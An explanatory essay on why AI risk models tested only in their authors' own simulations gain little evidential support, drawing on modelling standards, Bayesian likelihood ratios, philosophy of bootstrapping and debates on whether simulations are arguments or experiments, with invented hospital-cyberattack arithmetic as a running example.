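# Circular validation: what AI risk models gain from tests in their authors' own simulations

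## Risk models, simulations and what validation means

A risk model is a structured account, often with numbers, of how a harm happens and how likely or severe it is. Suppose a research team writes a theory of how AI accidents happen, turns it into a computer simulation and runs the simulation many thousands of times. The simulated accidents follow the pattern the theory predicts, and the team reports that the simulation has validated the theory.

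A circular validation is a test that a model is likely to pass because the model and the test share assumptions, whether or not those assumptions are true. The danger arises whenever the same people build both a model and the synthetic environment (any artificial test setting) in which they try it out. A team that runs such a test learns that its program produces what its equations imply. It doesn't learn whether real accidents follow the same pattern, and the simulation could perhaps never have produced a different result.

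*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is one real example of this. It develops a mathematical theory of what happens when many firms depend on AI agents (systems that take actions as well as give answers) that all share one underlying model. In a section of the first chapter headed "validating the phenomena", Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, check whether the effects their theory describes appear in their own simulation. One such effect is the loss of diversification, where a fault in the shared model hits every firm at once. Nagaraj and Lee call their numerical parameters illustrative and say that calibration to data from deployments and markets is the central problem they leave unsolved. "Validating" therefore has a much weaker meaning here than it does when an engineer tests an aircraft wing.

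### What a risk model contains

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of three terms: how often a sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does.

Take an invented example. Criminals try 200 times a year to break into hospital networks with the help of an AI system. The system produces working attack code in 30 percent of the attempts. Working code gets past the hospital's defences 10 percent of the time, and an intruder who is inside reaches the patient records half of the time. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is

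0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015

and the model predicts 200 × 0.015 = 3 thefts of records a year. If each theft costs $2 million, the expected annual loss is $6 million.

Every number in this chain and the structure of the chain itself are claims about the world. If the defences stop 98 percent of attacks instead of 90 percent, the expected loss falls to $1.2 million. The chain also omits a route to the harm if criminals can buy a stolen password, and correcting its three probabilities would not fix that omission.

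Simulation at this stage is often a way of doing arithmetic. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and an interval for each parameter, then use Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws from those ranges) to find the spread of possible losses. This is a sensible way to carry uncertainty through a calculation, but it does not test the model. Coding the hospital example as a simulator, with 200 attempts a year and random draws at the stated odds, would not test it either. Over many simulated years, the program will average three thefts a year, whether real hospitals lose their records thirty times a year or never.

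### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers use separate terms for activities that the team in the opening case treated as one. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines verification as determining how accurately a computer program solves a model's equations, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Calibration means setting a model's adjustable parameters so that its output fits chosen data. Engineers also call this tuning, as NASA (2026) notes in its handbook for models and simulations.

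The National Research Council explains the terms with a bowling ball. A team wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but its tower is only 60 metres high. The team's model assumes that gravity accelerates the ball at a constant rate *g* and that the air has no effect, so that the time to fall from a height *h* is

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*)

The team verifies the program by comparing its output with this exact solution. To calibrate the model, the team pretends to know only that *g* lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, so the predicted time for the 100-metre drop ranges from about 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. It then times falls from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a typical timing error of a tenth of a second, and narrows *g* to the values that fit these measurements. To validate the model, the team predicts the time for a 60-metre drop, which it has kept out of the calibration,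 and then drops the ball. In the Council's example, the measured time agrees well with the prediction.

The five lower drops could not validate the model, because they had already been used to set the value of *g*, and a good fit to them was partly a result of the fitting. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* states the general rule that validation must use data that were not used for calibration. The 60-metre drop could serve as validation because its result could have contradicted the model. With a basketball, which the air slows much more, the result might well have contradicted it, although the program would have passed verification just as easily. The Council cautions that even after a success at 60 metres, nobody has a formal way to say how much confidence the prediction for 100 metres deserves.

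NASA adds two terms. The "referent" is what the simulation's results are compared with: data from the real system, data from a similar system, an accepted theory or a more detailed simulation. The "domain of validation" is the range of inputs over which the model's results compare favourably with the referent. For the bowling ball, the referent is a real ball and the domain reaches up to 60 metres. If a theory of AI accidents has been tested only in its authors' own simulator, the referent is that simulator and the domain of validation does not extend beyond it.

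*Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical paper on the reliability of simulations, reports that the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Margaret Morrison both doubt that verification can always be separated from validation. Morrison nevertheless holds that validation is more important for judging whether a simulation is reliable. For AI risk models, the distinction is worth keeping even where the two are hard to separate, because a claim of validation that rests only on verification involves no comparison between the model and the real world.

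### Three kinds of synthetic environment

The generator of a synthetic environment is the set of rules, parameters and scenario designs that produce its events. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which uses simulated scenarios to assess AI systems, treats every result as conditional on the generator. It asks users of its method to report the generator's assumptions, what they calibrated the generator to, and how far the results shift when they vary the main parameters. Where the calibration is weak, the paper treats results as bounds under stated assumptions, not as estimates of real-world frequencies. The importance of this dependence on the generator varies with how much of the outcome the simulation's authors wrote into it.

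Researchers who build a numerical simulator specify nearly everything in it. Nagaraj and Lee chose the equations for their simulated agents, the strength of the links between agents and the size of the shocks. The details of each run are random, but they also set the probabilities. The results can still surprise them, because people are bad at foreseeing what a set of equations implies. Simulators are useful for discovering those implications, but researchers learn about the equations this way, not about the real world.

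When authors test a method on artificial records generated by a program, they determine the result a little less directly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, does this with artificial work sessions. For each session, the program draws a hidden probability that the task will fail and generates risk scores for the agent's individual actions, scattered around that probability. It then combines the scores, giving extra weight to the worst ones, and converts the result into an estimated probability of failure. Because the scores were generated from the hidden probability, the estimate should follow it fairly closely. The paper rightly concludes that the artificial sessions serve as a stress test for insurance policies but do not by themselves validate the risk estimates, which requires records of real agents at work.

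A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which real AI systems act out invented scenarios. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests its own predictions on 400 sandbox test cases. A sandbox loosely resembles what NASA calls a "virtual" simulation, in which real actors operate a simulated system, like pilots in a flight simulator. However, NASA counts any simulation that consists only of computation as "constructive", its term for simulated actors in a simulated system. Researchers who build a sandbox choose the situation, the tools and the definition of failure, but not what the AI system does, so they can learn something about its behaviour that they did not build in. They learn much less about how often such situations arise outside the sandbox, because they chose how many scenarios of each sort to include.

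### Why agreement is only partial confirmation

Even comparing a model with the real world leaves some questions about it open. The best-known argument for this comes from the earth sciences. In the early 1990s, government agencies wanted assurance about models of groundwater and radioactive waste, especially for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied that nobody can establish this.

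Oreskes and colleagues begin with the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a proof in arithmetic, the terms have fixed meanings and nothing from outside can interfere, so one can prove a statement true. Most statements about the world are open. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the author is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete. Models of nature are incomplete in the same way. Modellers never know all the inputs, their models miss whatever happens at scales finer than the grid, and their measurements rest on further assumptions. In a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes sorts these gaps into three groups: how the modeller frames the problem, how well the equations describe the processes, and how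 well the numbers represent the parts of the system.

Every test of a model therefore also relies on many auxiliary assumptions, and if the prediction fails, the fault may lie with any of them. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel each other. In the hospital example, suppose that the AI system really produces working code in 10 percent of attempts, and that the defences let through 30 percent of the attacks that use it. The product is still 0.015 and the prediction is still three thefts a year, so a record of three thefts a year fits this version and the original equally well. But if a better AI system raises the rate of working code to 90 percent, the original predicts 9 thefts a year and this version predicts 27, and the hospital's security budget depends on which is right.

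Concluding from a match that the model is true is therefore a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, because a false model's output can also match the observations. Oreskes gives the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets more accurately than Copernicus's system did until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits decades later. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that a match does provide confirmation, which is always partial and grows with the number and variety of the observations.

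Oreskes and colleagues are harder on two common practices. One was to calibrate a model on half of the data and "verify" it on the other half. Modellers almost always had to adjust the model again after the second step, so that step was really more calibration, and the resulting fit was a "forced empirical adequacy". The other practice was to compare a numerical solution with an exact mathematical one. Agreement between the two, they write, implies nothing about whether either corresponds to material reality, and they prefer to call the exercise bench-marking. The same applies when a theory agrees with a simulator that its authors derived from it. Models that had passed as validated also had a poor record. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models with later events, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

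One may object that if no model of an open system can be valid, a weather forecast and a horoscope fail by the same standard, and the word "validation" loses its use. The National Research Council avoids this problem by treating validation as a quantitative assessment of differences, relative to an intended use, rather than a yes-or-no question. Oreskes and colleagues are close to this view, since they also say that confirmation comes in degrees and recommend plain grades such as good, fair and poor. Both texts assume that the evidence comes from comparing the model with observations of what it describes. A match is then stronger evidence the less likely it would have been if the model were wrong.

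### Why AI risk models turn to synthetic tests

For many risks such observations exist, and the standard way to check a risk model is to compare its past predictions with what happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the example of flood insurance, where actuaries can check a flood model against flood records. Such a comparison can expose a large error. In the spring of 1997 the US National Weather Service issued two outlooks for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, of 47.5 and 49 feet, and the town prepared for 51 feet. As Oreskes recounts, the river crested at 54.11 feet and did between $1 billion and $2 billion of damage. Both outlooks were more than five feet too low, and this was clear within weeks.

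AI risk modellers have no record of outcomes like the one a river gauge provides. Jackson and colleagues write that the catastrophes these models describe have not occurred, and that near-misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Waiting for more data would not solve the problem, because nobody can show that a model is valid without outcomes, and the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes.

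Smaller incidents do happen, but the records of them are incomplete. According to the workshop report, developers tend to publicise good results and not failures. Incident reports often show that something went wrong but not which tools or abilities of the AI system played a part, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's contribution. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, it also becomes harder to find out what they would have achieved without it. *RiskNet* (2026), a large data set that groups multilingual news reports into separate incidents and classifies them by type of risk, fills part of the gap. However, it includes only incidents that journalists reported, and it cannot provide data on catastrophes that have not happened.

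The absence of disasters provides some evidence about risk, but it is imprecise. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high a credible estimate of that risk can be. If attacks came at random at an average rate of one a year, the probability of ten years without an attack would be about 1 in 22,000, so such a period would almost rule out that rate. The probability would be 90 percent at one attack per century and 99 percent at one per thousand years. Ten years without an attack would barely help distinguish these two rates, although the first implies ten times as much danger as the second.

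Governments are asking for the models anyway. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers who sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, a term that Jackson and colleagues note it does not define. Without outcome data, modellers can consult experts or AI systems playing the part of experts, check whether a model's results stay stable when its inputs change, or test one link of a chain in a controlled trial. In an "uplift" study, for instance, researchers give novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a set challenge. In the hospital example, such a trial would provide evidence about only the first of the three probabilities, the one for working attack code.

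Compared with these, synthetic environments are fast and let anyone repeat a test, and they can simulate events that nobody would want to happen. The experts at the workshop were cautious about experimental data in general. They agreed that benchmark and evaluation results indicate whether an AI system has a capability, but are a poor measure of how likely or how harmful its use would be. Papers in the field can still use the word "validated" loosely. Murray and colleagues describe their method in the abstract as "validated through extensive application" to AI-assisted cyberattacks, but say in the body of the paper that scarce data on realised harms make it hard to validate risk models empirically. Applying a method extensively can show that it is workable and that experts can supply the numbers it needs. Checking whether the resulting loss estimates are right requires records of actual losses,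 and few exist so far.

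## What makes a validation circular and how much a passed test is worth

Authors who lack records of real losses can still report that their model passed a test in a simulation they built. The case for giving such a report no weight at all has three premises:

1. A result supports a claim only if the result is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. In an environment that the authors built, the result follows from the authors' assumptions.
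3. The authors put those assumptions in whether or not they are true.

If all three premises hold, the result does not support the claim. The first is sound, but the other two hold fully for some synthetic tests and only partly for others.

### How well the premises hold

The requirement that a result be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief given evidence. The rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A medical test that is positive for every patient, sick or healthy, has a ratio of 1, so its result doesn't change the odds. Philosophers have also expressed the idea without probabilities. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), finds it in Karl Popper's view that a theory is testable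 only if it is falsifiable, and traces the idea back to Francis Bacon.

The bowling-ball example shows where the second premise needs care. Suppose the team has no tower and simulates the 60-metre drop instead. Its simulator uses the same equation as its model, so the ball lands after about 3.5 seconds, as predicted. A simulated basketball also lands after 3.5 seconds, although air would delay a real one, because the simulator and the model both leave out air resistance. If the team then adds air resistance to the simulator, using wind-tunnel measurements, the simulated basketball lands later than predicted and the model fails the test. The team wrote both simulators, and both results follow from what it put in. But only the simulator without air resistance shares the model's doubtful assumption that air can be ignored, so only that simulator wrongly confirms the model's prediction for the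 basketball.

The result of a sandbox test follows only partly from the authors' assumptions, because the authors do not control the AI system's behaviour. But they can still build their theory into the scenarios. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, for example, uses scenarios that correspond to factors in the framework under test.

As for the third premise, authors usually have reasons for their assumptions. In the hospital example, the assumption that 10 percent of attacks get past the defences might come from records of 500 real attacks. The three simulated thefts a year would then rest partly on good evidence. But that evidence is the attack records, and a reader who has studied them learns nothing more about real hospitals from a simulation that repeats them. Similarly, in the wind-tunnel case, the measurements are the evidence, and the simulation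 calculates what they imply for the model.

Counting such evidence again is like a mistake Ludwig Wittgenstein describes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which someone buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. The first copy may be good evidence, because reporters gathered the news in it. A second copy could at most reveal a misprint in the first, much as a second run of a simulation could reveal a fault in the computer. Wittgenstein also describes a person who tries to justify the dimensions of an imaginary bridge by imagining load tests on its material. He writes that this person has only imagined justifying the dimensions.

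These cases show that circularity is a matter of degree. A test is circular to the extent that it shares assumptions with the model that would make a pass likely even if those assumptions were false. Who built the test matters only because authors are especially likely to build their own assumptions into it. A simulator that leaves out the air is an equally circular test of the falling-ball model whether the team or a stranger built it. Circularity also depends on the claim, since a run that is circular as support for a theory about real accidents can still show what the equations imply without being circular.

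### The value of a pass

Readers often cannot tell whether shared assumptions settled the outcome. The fixed-outcome probability, *s*, is the probability a reader assigns to the model passing by construction, whatever the world is like. If a hospital simulator draws thefts at the model's own odds, anyone who reads the code can see that *s* is 1. A reader who has only a short description of a simulator might put *s* at one half.

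If the outcome is not fixed, let *a* be the probability of a pass when the claim is true and *b* the probability of a pass when it is false. A fixed test always gives a pass, and the remaining share of cases, 1 − *s*, works like an ordinary test. The overall probability of a pass is therefore *s* + (1 − *s*)*a* if the claim is true and *s* + (1 − *s*)*b* if it is false, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is

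(*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

A fairly good test might have *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2. If the outcome is certainly open (*s* = 0), a pass has a ratio of 4.5, and a reader who began with even odds should give the claim a probability of 82 percent. At *s* = 0.5, the ratio is 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, and the same reader reaches 61 percent. At *s* = 0.9, the ratio is 1.08, and the reader moves from 50 to 52 percent.

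Making the test harder does not avoid this loss. The top of the fraction cannot exceed 1 and the bottom cannot fall below *s*, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*s*. A reader who sees an even chance that the outcome was fixed can at most double the odds on the claim. Multiplying the odds by ten requires an *s* of at most one in ten. All three quantities in the formula usually have to be estimated by judgement, so it is useful that this limit depends only on *s*.

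The formula uses the same *s* whether the claim is true or false, which assumes that the authors were equally likely to build the claim into the simulation either way. If they had good evidence, they would build it in more often when it is true. With *s* at 0.7 for a true claim and 0.3 for a false one, the ratio for a pass is 0.97/0.44, or 2.2 instead of 1.58. The extra support comes from whatever guided the authors, such as the attack records. Readers who have never seen those records can reasonably treat the simulation as a sign of what informed people believe, but readers who have already taken them into account should use a single value of *s* to avoid counting the records twice.

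### Why a failure counts for more

A test with a fixed outcome cannot produce a failure, so a failure shows that the outcome was open. The probability of a failure is (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) if the claim is true and (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*) if it is false. The factor 1 − *s* cancels in the ratio of the two, which is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) = 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, at every value of *s* below 1. A reader who began with even odds should then give the claim a probability of 11 percent. Failing a synthetic test that the authors built is therefore much stronger evidence against a theory than passing one is in its favor.

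This imbalance arises because the test almost always gives a pass. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can knowingly set up an inquiry that they should expect to raise the support for a claim. The possible gains and losses, each weighted by its probability, must cancel out, as they do in the formula. Starting from even odds, with *s* = 0, a pass has a probability of 55 percent and adds 32 percentage points, while a failure has a probability of 45 percent and takes away 39. With *s* = 0.9, a pass has a probability of 95.5 percent but adds less than 2 points, while a failure still takes away 39.

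Salow gives the example of a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The case sounds strong, but the juror knew beforehand that the prosecution would present only incriminating facts. If these facts are no more damning than one would expect from a one-sided presentation, they should not make the juror more confident of guilt. Readers of a risk paper are in the same position if they know that its authors chose the simulation to display their theory.

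Coding errors weaken the evidence from a failure, because every simulated test relies on the auxiliary assumption that the program works. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, discuss the general difficulty of deciding what to blame for a failed prediction, known as the Duhem-Quine thesis. If there is a 5 percent chance of a coding error that makes the test fail in any case, the ratio for a failure weakens from 1/8 to 1/5.6 at *s* = 0, to 1/4.4 at *s* = 0.5 and to 1/2.1 at *s* = 0.9. The more certain it was that a working program would produce a pass, the more likely it is that a coding error explains the failure. The same error leaves the ratio for a pass unchanged, because it lowers both probabilities of a pass by the same factor. An error that produces passes is another way for the outcome to be fixed, so it belongs in *s*.

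Authors who expect a pass also look harder for errors after a failure than after a success. If they change something after each failure, try up to three times and report only the last result, a false claim has a 49 percent chance of passing instead of 20 percent, provided each attempt has the same odds. Even at *s* = 0, the ratio of the reported pass falls from 4.5 to about 2. Readers of the final paper don't see the earlier failures, which would have been more informative than the pass.

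### Why repeated passes do not add up

Papers often report many successful tests in one synthetic environment. If shared assumptions fix the outcome there, they fix it for every test, so the ratio for *n* passes in a row is

(*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*ⁿ) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*ⁿ)

With the same values of *a* and *b* as before, this gives the following likelihood ratios:

| Fixed-outcome probability *s* | One pass | Two passes | Ten passes | One failure |
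|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 3.4 million | 1/8 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1/8 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1/8 |

At *s* = 0.5, a second pass adds a little evidence for the claim, but ten passes are weaker evidence than one. A true claim still fails an open test one time in ten, so it has only a 35 percent chance of passing ten times in a row, compared with 100 percent in a fixed test. A perfect record is therefore a reason to suspect that the test was fixed. For a reader who began with even odds on the claim, ten passes raise the probability of a fixed outcome from 50 to 85 percent.

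Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police identity parades, where witnesses try to pick out the culprit from a line of people. They used figures from an earlier experiment, in which witnesses identified a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They also assumed that one parade in a hundred is so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 percent with three unanimous witnesses and declines as more witnesses agree. Gunn and colleagues find a similar insight in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges voted to convict.

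Gunn and colleagues assume that a hidden fault affects only 1 percent of identity parades. A fault rate *s* many times higher seems reasonable for an untested simulator written to display a theory by the people who proposed it, so unanimous results should arouse suspicion sooner. Gunn and colleagues also show how a rare fault can limit a strong test. Cryptographers test whether a number is prime by repeating a procedure that catches a non-prime at least 75 percent of the time. After 64 rounds, the calculated chance of a mistake is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But over a month, there is roughly a 3 in 10 trillion chance that a memory error will change the program so that it accepts every number. This is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated risk, and further rounds don't reduce it.

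By the same logic, one failure can make a record of passes more convincing. Nine passes and one failure at *s* = 0.5 give a likelihood ratio of about 95,000, because the failure rules out a fixed outcome and the nine passes then count in full. This figure assumes that the tests are independent when the outcome is open and that the code has no errors. If each test has a 5 percent chance of failing because of a coding error, the ratio drops to 2.1, since an error could easily have caused the one failure in a series that was otherwise bound to pass.

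Whether repeating a test helps depends on how an unreliable source behaves. Bovens and Hartmann model it as a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability regardless of the truth. In their numerical example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent, and the instrument is equally likely to be fully reliable or a coin toss. One positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 62.5 percent. Their formulas give 67 percent after a second positive report on the same prediction. Repetition helps here because a coin toss would probably have given mixed results.

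Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science rarely give random answers, as a coin toss would. A researcher who calculates a correlation twice with the same software and data will get the same answer both times, even if the correlation is misleading evidence of a cause. Claveau therefore treats unreliable sources as systematically biased. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, add that a long run of agreement from one instrument never becomes grounds for suspicion in the randomiser model, because the model leaves out both systematic bias and the random errors of good instruments. An author-built simulator is much more like Claveau's software than like a coin, because its rules and probabilities stay the same between runs even though its random draws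 vary.

Even when an unreliable instrument reports at random, Bovens and Hartmann find cases in which a second success lowers confidence in a hypothesis, if the same instrument checks two different predictions. Suppose the instrument has an even chance of being reliable and, when unreliable, gives positive reports 90 percent of the time whether or not the prediction is true. Each prediction comes true 30 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 54.5 percent, and a second, about the other prediction, lowers it to 52.3 percent. This result is relevant to authors who confirm one effect of their theory after another in a single simulator.

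Passes in separate environments are worth far more. If ten environments each had their own independent even chance of a fixed outcome, ten passes would have a likelihood ratio of about 99 instead of 1.35. Full independence is hard to achieve, though. Claveau cites the OPERA physics experiment, which appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. A second group, ICARUS, checked the result with a different detector but the same neutrino beam from the CERN laboratory. This check could expose a defect in OPERA's detector, and such a defect turned out to be the cause, but a fault in the beam could have misled both groups. Similarly, errors in published attack rates could mislead two teams that use them to build separate simulators.

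### The gauge that vouches for itself

Philosophers call a similar problem bootstrapping. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver called Roxanne has never checked her fuel gauge against the tank itself. Each day she reads the gauge, believes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and concludes that the reading was right. After many days she infers from this flawless record that the gauge is reliable. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, each of Roxanne's steps appears justified under reliabilism, and so does her absurd conclusion. Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem arises for every theory of knowledge on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable.

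Titelbaum explains the fault as a "no-lose investigation", which meets three conditions. The investigator starts with no justification for believing the claim, knows that the investigation will not justify believing the opposite, and knows that it will justify believing the claim if the claim is true. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification cannot allow all three at once, except in special cases such as memory loss.

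He illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, using true stories if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king still has no justification for believing the rumour, because he would have heard such stories in either case. Authors whose simulator cannot contradict their theory are in the same position. They know before the first run that they will see the predicted pattern, so seeing it should not change their minds about real accidents. A likelihood ratio of 1 leads to the same verdict, but this argument does not require anyone to assign probabilities.

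One reply is that some processes are trustworthy even though they can give only one answer. Vogel points out that the process by which people come to believe they are conscious can never lead them to conclude that they are not. Titelbaum responds that this case does not meet his conditions, because anyone able to investigate the question already has justification for believing that they are conscious, so the process does not create it. A new risk theory is different because it still lacks support, which is why researchers test it.

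James Van Cleve raised a more serious worry, that a ban on bootstrapping leads to scepticism, because people seem to have no way to check their senses without using them. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) examined circular attempts of this kind to justify trust in a source of belief, and came to a mostly optimistic conclusion. Titelbaum takes another response from Crispin Wright, that people may trust basic sources such as perception without first justifying that trust. But this entitlement would hardly cover a newly written simulator. A simulator is also easier to check than the senses, because records of real incidents, where they exist, can serve as an independent check.

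Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, places Roxanne's mistake earlier, when she first believes the gauge. In his view, using a questionable source to judge its own reliability is no worse than using it to judge anything else. So if nobody has shown that a simulator represents AI accidents, testing a rival team's theory in it instead of its builders' own will not reveal much about AI accidents either. The rival theory may well fail, so its outcome is not fixed, but if it is as likely to pass when false as when true, *a* equals *b* and the likelihood ratio is 1 even with *s* at zero.

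Barnett's second example shows that a source's own claim to be reliable can be weak evidence. A traveller visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves both answer yes, and fools do so half of the time, so a no would prove that the stranger is a fool. If the three types are equally common, a yes raises the probability that the stranger is a knight from 33 to 40 percent, and only because a fool might have said no.

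### Overfitting and arguments that assume their conclusion

Overfitting means fitting a model so closely to one sample of data that it reproduces that sample's accidents. Suppose hospitals lose records to theft three times a year on average, but a team has data from only one unlucky year, with six thefts, and tunes its model to predict six. Data from the next few years will probably expose the error. Fresh data from the same source will not expose circularity, because a simulator that draws thefts at the model's own odds will match the model in every new batch of simulated years. Circularity can also occur without tuning. The falling-ball model would pass in the airless simulator even if the team had never adjusted a parameter. Double-counting, which means using the same data to tune a model and to support it, is closer to overfitting. The "inverse crime", which means testing a method on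 data generated by the same model that the method uses to interpret data, is a form of circularity.

Circular validation also differs from an argument that assumes its conclusion. The argument that AI agents are dangerous because they are unsafe is valid, since its conclusion must be true if its premise is. It is useless only because nobody who doubts the conclusion would grant the premise. In a circular validation, the derivation of the simulated pattern from the equations may be faultless and even surprising, but conclusions about real accidents don't follow logically from that pattern, and the simulation gives little or no reason to draw them. Circular validation is also harder to spot, because the assumption that fixes a simulation's outcome may be a default setting in code that the reader never sees, whereas a careful reader can find a question-begging premise in the text of an argument.

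## What a theory's own simulator can show

People who run a simulator built on their own theory often see results they did not expect. Philosophers of science disagree about what sort of knowledge these results provide. Some compare a simulation to a long argument, which can only bring out what its premises already contain, while others compare it to an experiment, which can produce new information about the world.

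### Argument or experiment

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, defend the first view. They distinguish two ways to gain knowledge. In discovery, people observe the world, often after interfering with it, as Robert Millikan did when he suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to measure the charge of an electron. In inference, people work out what follows, certainly or very probably, from what they already know. A computer simulation has no contact with the hospitals, particles or markets it represents, so Beisbart and Norton conclude that it can yield knowledge about them only by inference.

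A Monte Carlo simulation also works out what a model's premises imply, even though nobody can foresee its random numbers. Modellers aren't trying to learn about the source of those numbers, so a Geiger counter, a roulette wheel and a few lines of code serve equally well if their numbers follow the right distribution. In the hospital example, each simulated year is a calculation from the model's premises for one set of draws. Since the average of a large random sample is usually close to the expected value, modellers can conclude from the average of many simulated years that the premises imply about three thefts a year.

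An argument can still be informative. Beisbart and Norton point out that people do not know the square root of 234,398 until they work it out. An argument can also be too long for a person to follow. Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, relied on a computer to solve about 100,000 optimisation problems. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and could not confirm every part.

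The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* contrasts this tradition with one that links simulation to laboratory practice. Wendy Parker argues that a simulation study is literally an experiment, because researchers put a physical system, the programmed computer, into a starting state and observe what it does. Margaret Morrison holds that many simulations are experiments because they depend on models in the same way experiments do. Eric Winsberg stresses the work surrounding the calculation. The encyclopedia reports his broad definition of simulation, which includes choosing a model, implementing it, studying the output and justifying the conclusions researchers draw from it.

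Supporters of the argument view have a good reply to the point about hardware. If the hospital team moves its program to a different computer, it has a new physical system but the same result about hospitals. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert, in *Computer simulations as experiments*, accordingly hold that a simulation yields information about its target because of what the program's symbols represent, not because of the physical machine. Beisbart (2018), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, adds that an experimenter must intervene on a system and observe its reaction, and that simulation users do this to neither the hardware nor the target.

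On the other side, *Why computer simulations are not inferences* grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments but denies that they work like arguments in practice. People who use a simulation decide whether to trust its output, much as they would with an instrument, rather than going through its steps and accepting each one. The paper therefore calls simulations "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. Parker argues that this need not make them inferior, because relevant similarity matters more than shared material. For forecasting tomorrow's weather, a computer model is more useful than a laboratory tank of real air and water.

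The weather example also shows why settling the dispute would not establish whether a risk model is right. Forecasters know that their computer models resemble the atmosphere in the relevant respects because they compare forecasts with the weather every day. A simulation of AI accidents needs outside evidence on either view, whether for the premises of an argument or for the resemblance between an experimental surrogate and real accidents. The argument view is more useful to readers of a risk paper because it gives them a practical check, which is to find the premise that produces the result and ask what evidence supports it. But this view does not cover sandboxes, where observing how real AI systems behave counts as discovery in Beisbart and Norton's sense.

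### Consequences that nobody foresaw

The formula for the value of a passed test assumes that readers know what each claim implies. Real people don't, which accounts for much of what they learn from a simulator. In the simplest case, the team discovers a coding error, as when the hospital program outputs thirty thefts a year but the premises imply three.

A run can also show that an outcome is possible under a set of assumptions. For example, thefts can rise even as defences improve. In one run, better defences let only 5 percent of attacks through instead of 10 percent, but cheaper AI tools raise the number of attempts from 200 to 500. The model then predicts 500 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.75 thefts a year, more than the original three. This refutes the claim that better defences must lead to fewer thefts, even if every number is invented, but it is not evidence that thefts are rising anywhere.

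Modellers can also vary the inputs to find out where better data would help most. Suppose experts put the chance that the AI system produces working code between 25 and 35 percent, and the share of attacks that get past the defences between 2 and 20 percent. Varying only the first gives predictions between 2.5 and 3.5 thefts a year, while varying only the second gives predictions between 0.6 and 6, so the team should study the defences first. This conclusion requires no records of thefts, but it depends on the experts' ranges and the structure of the chain.

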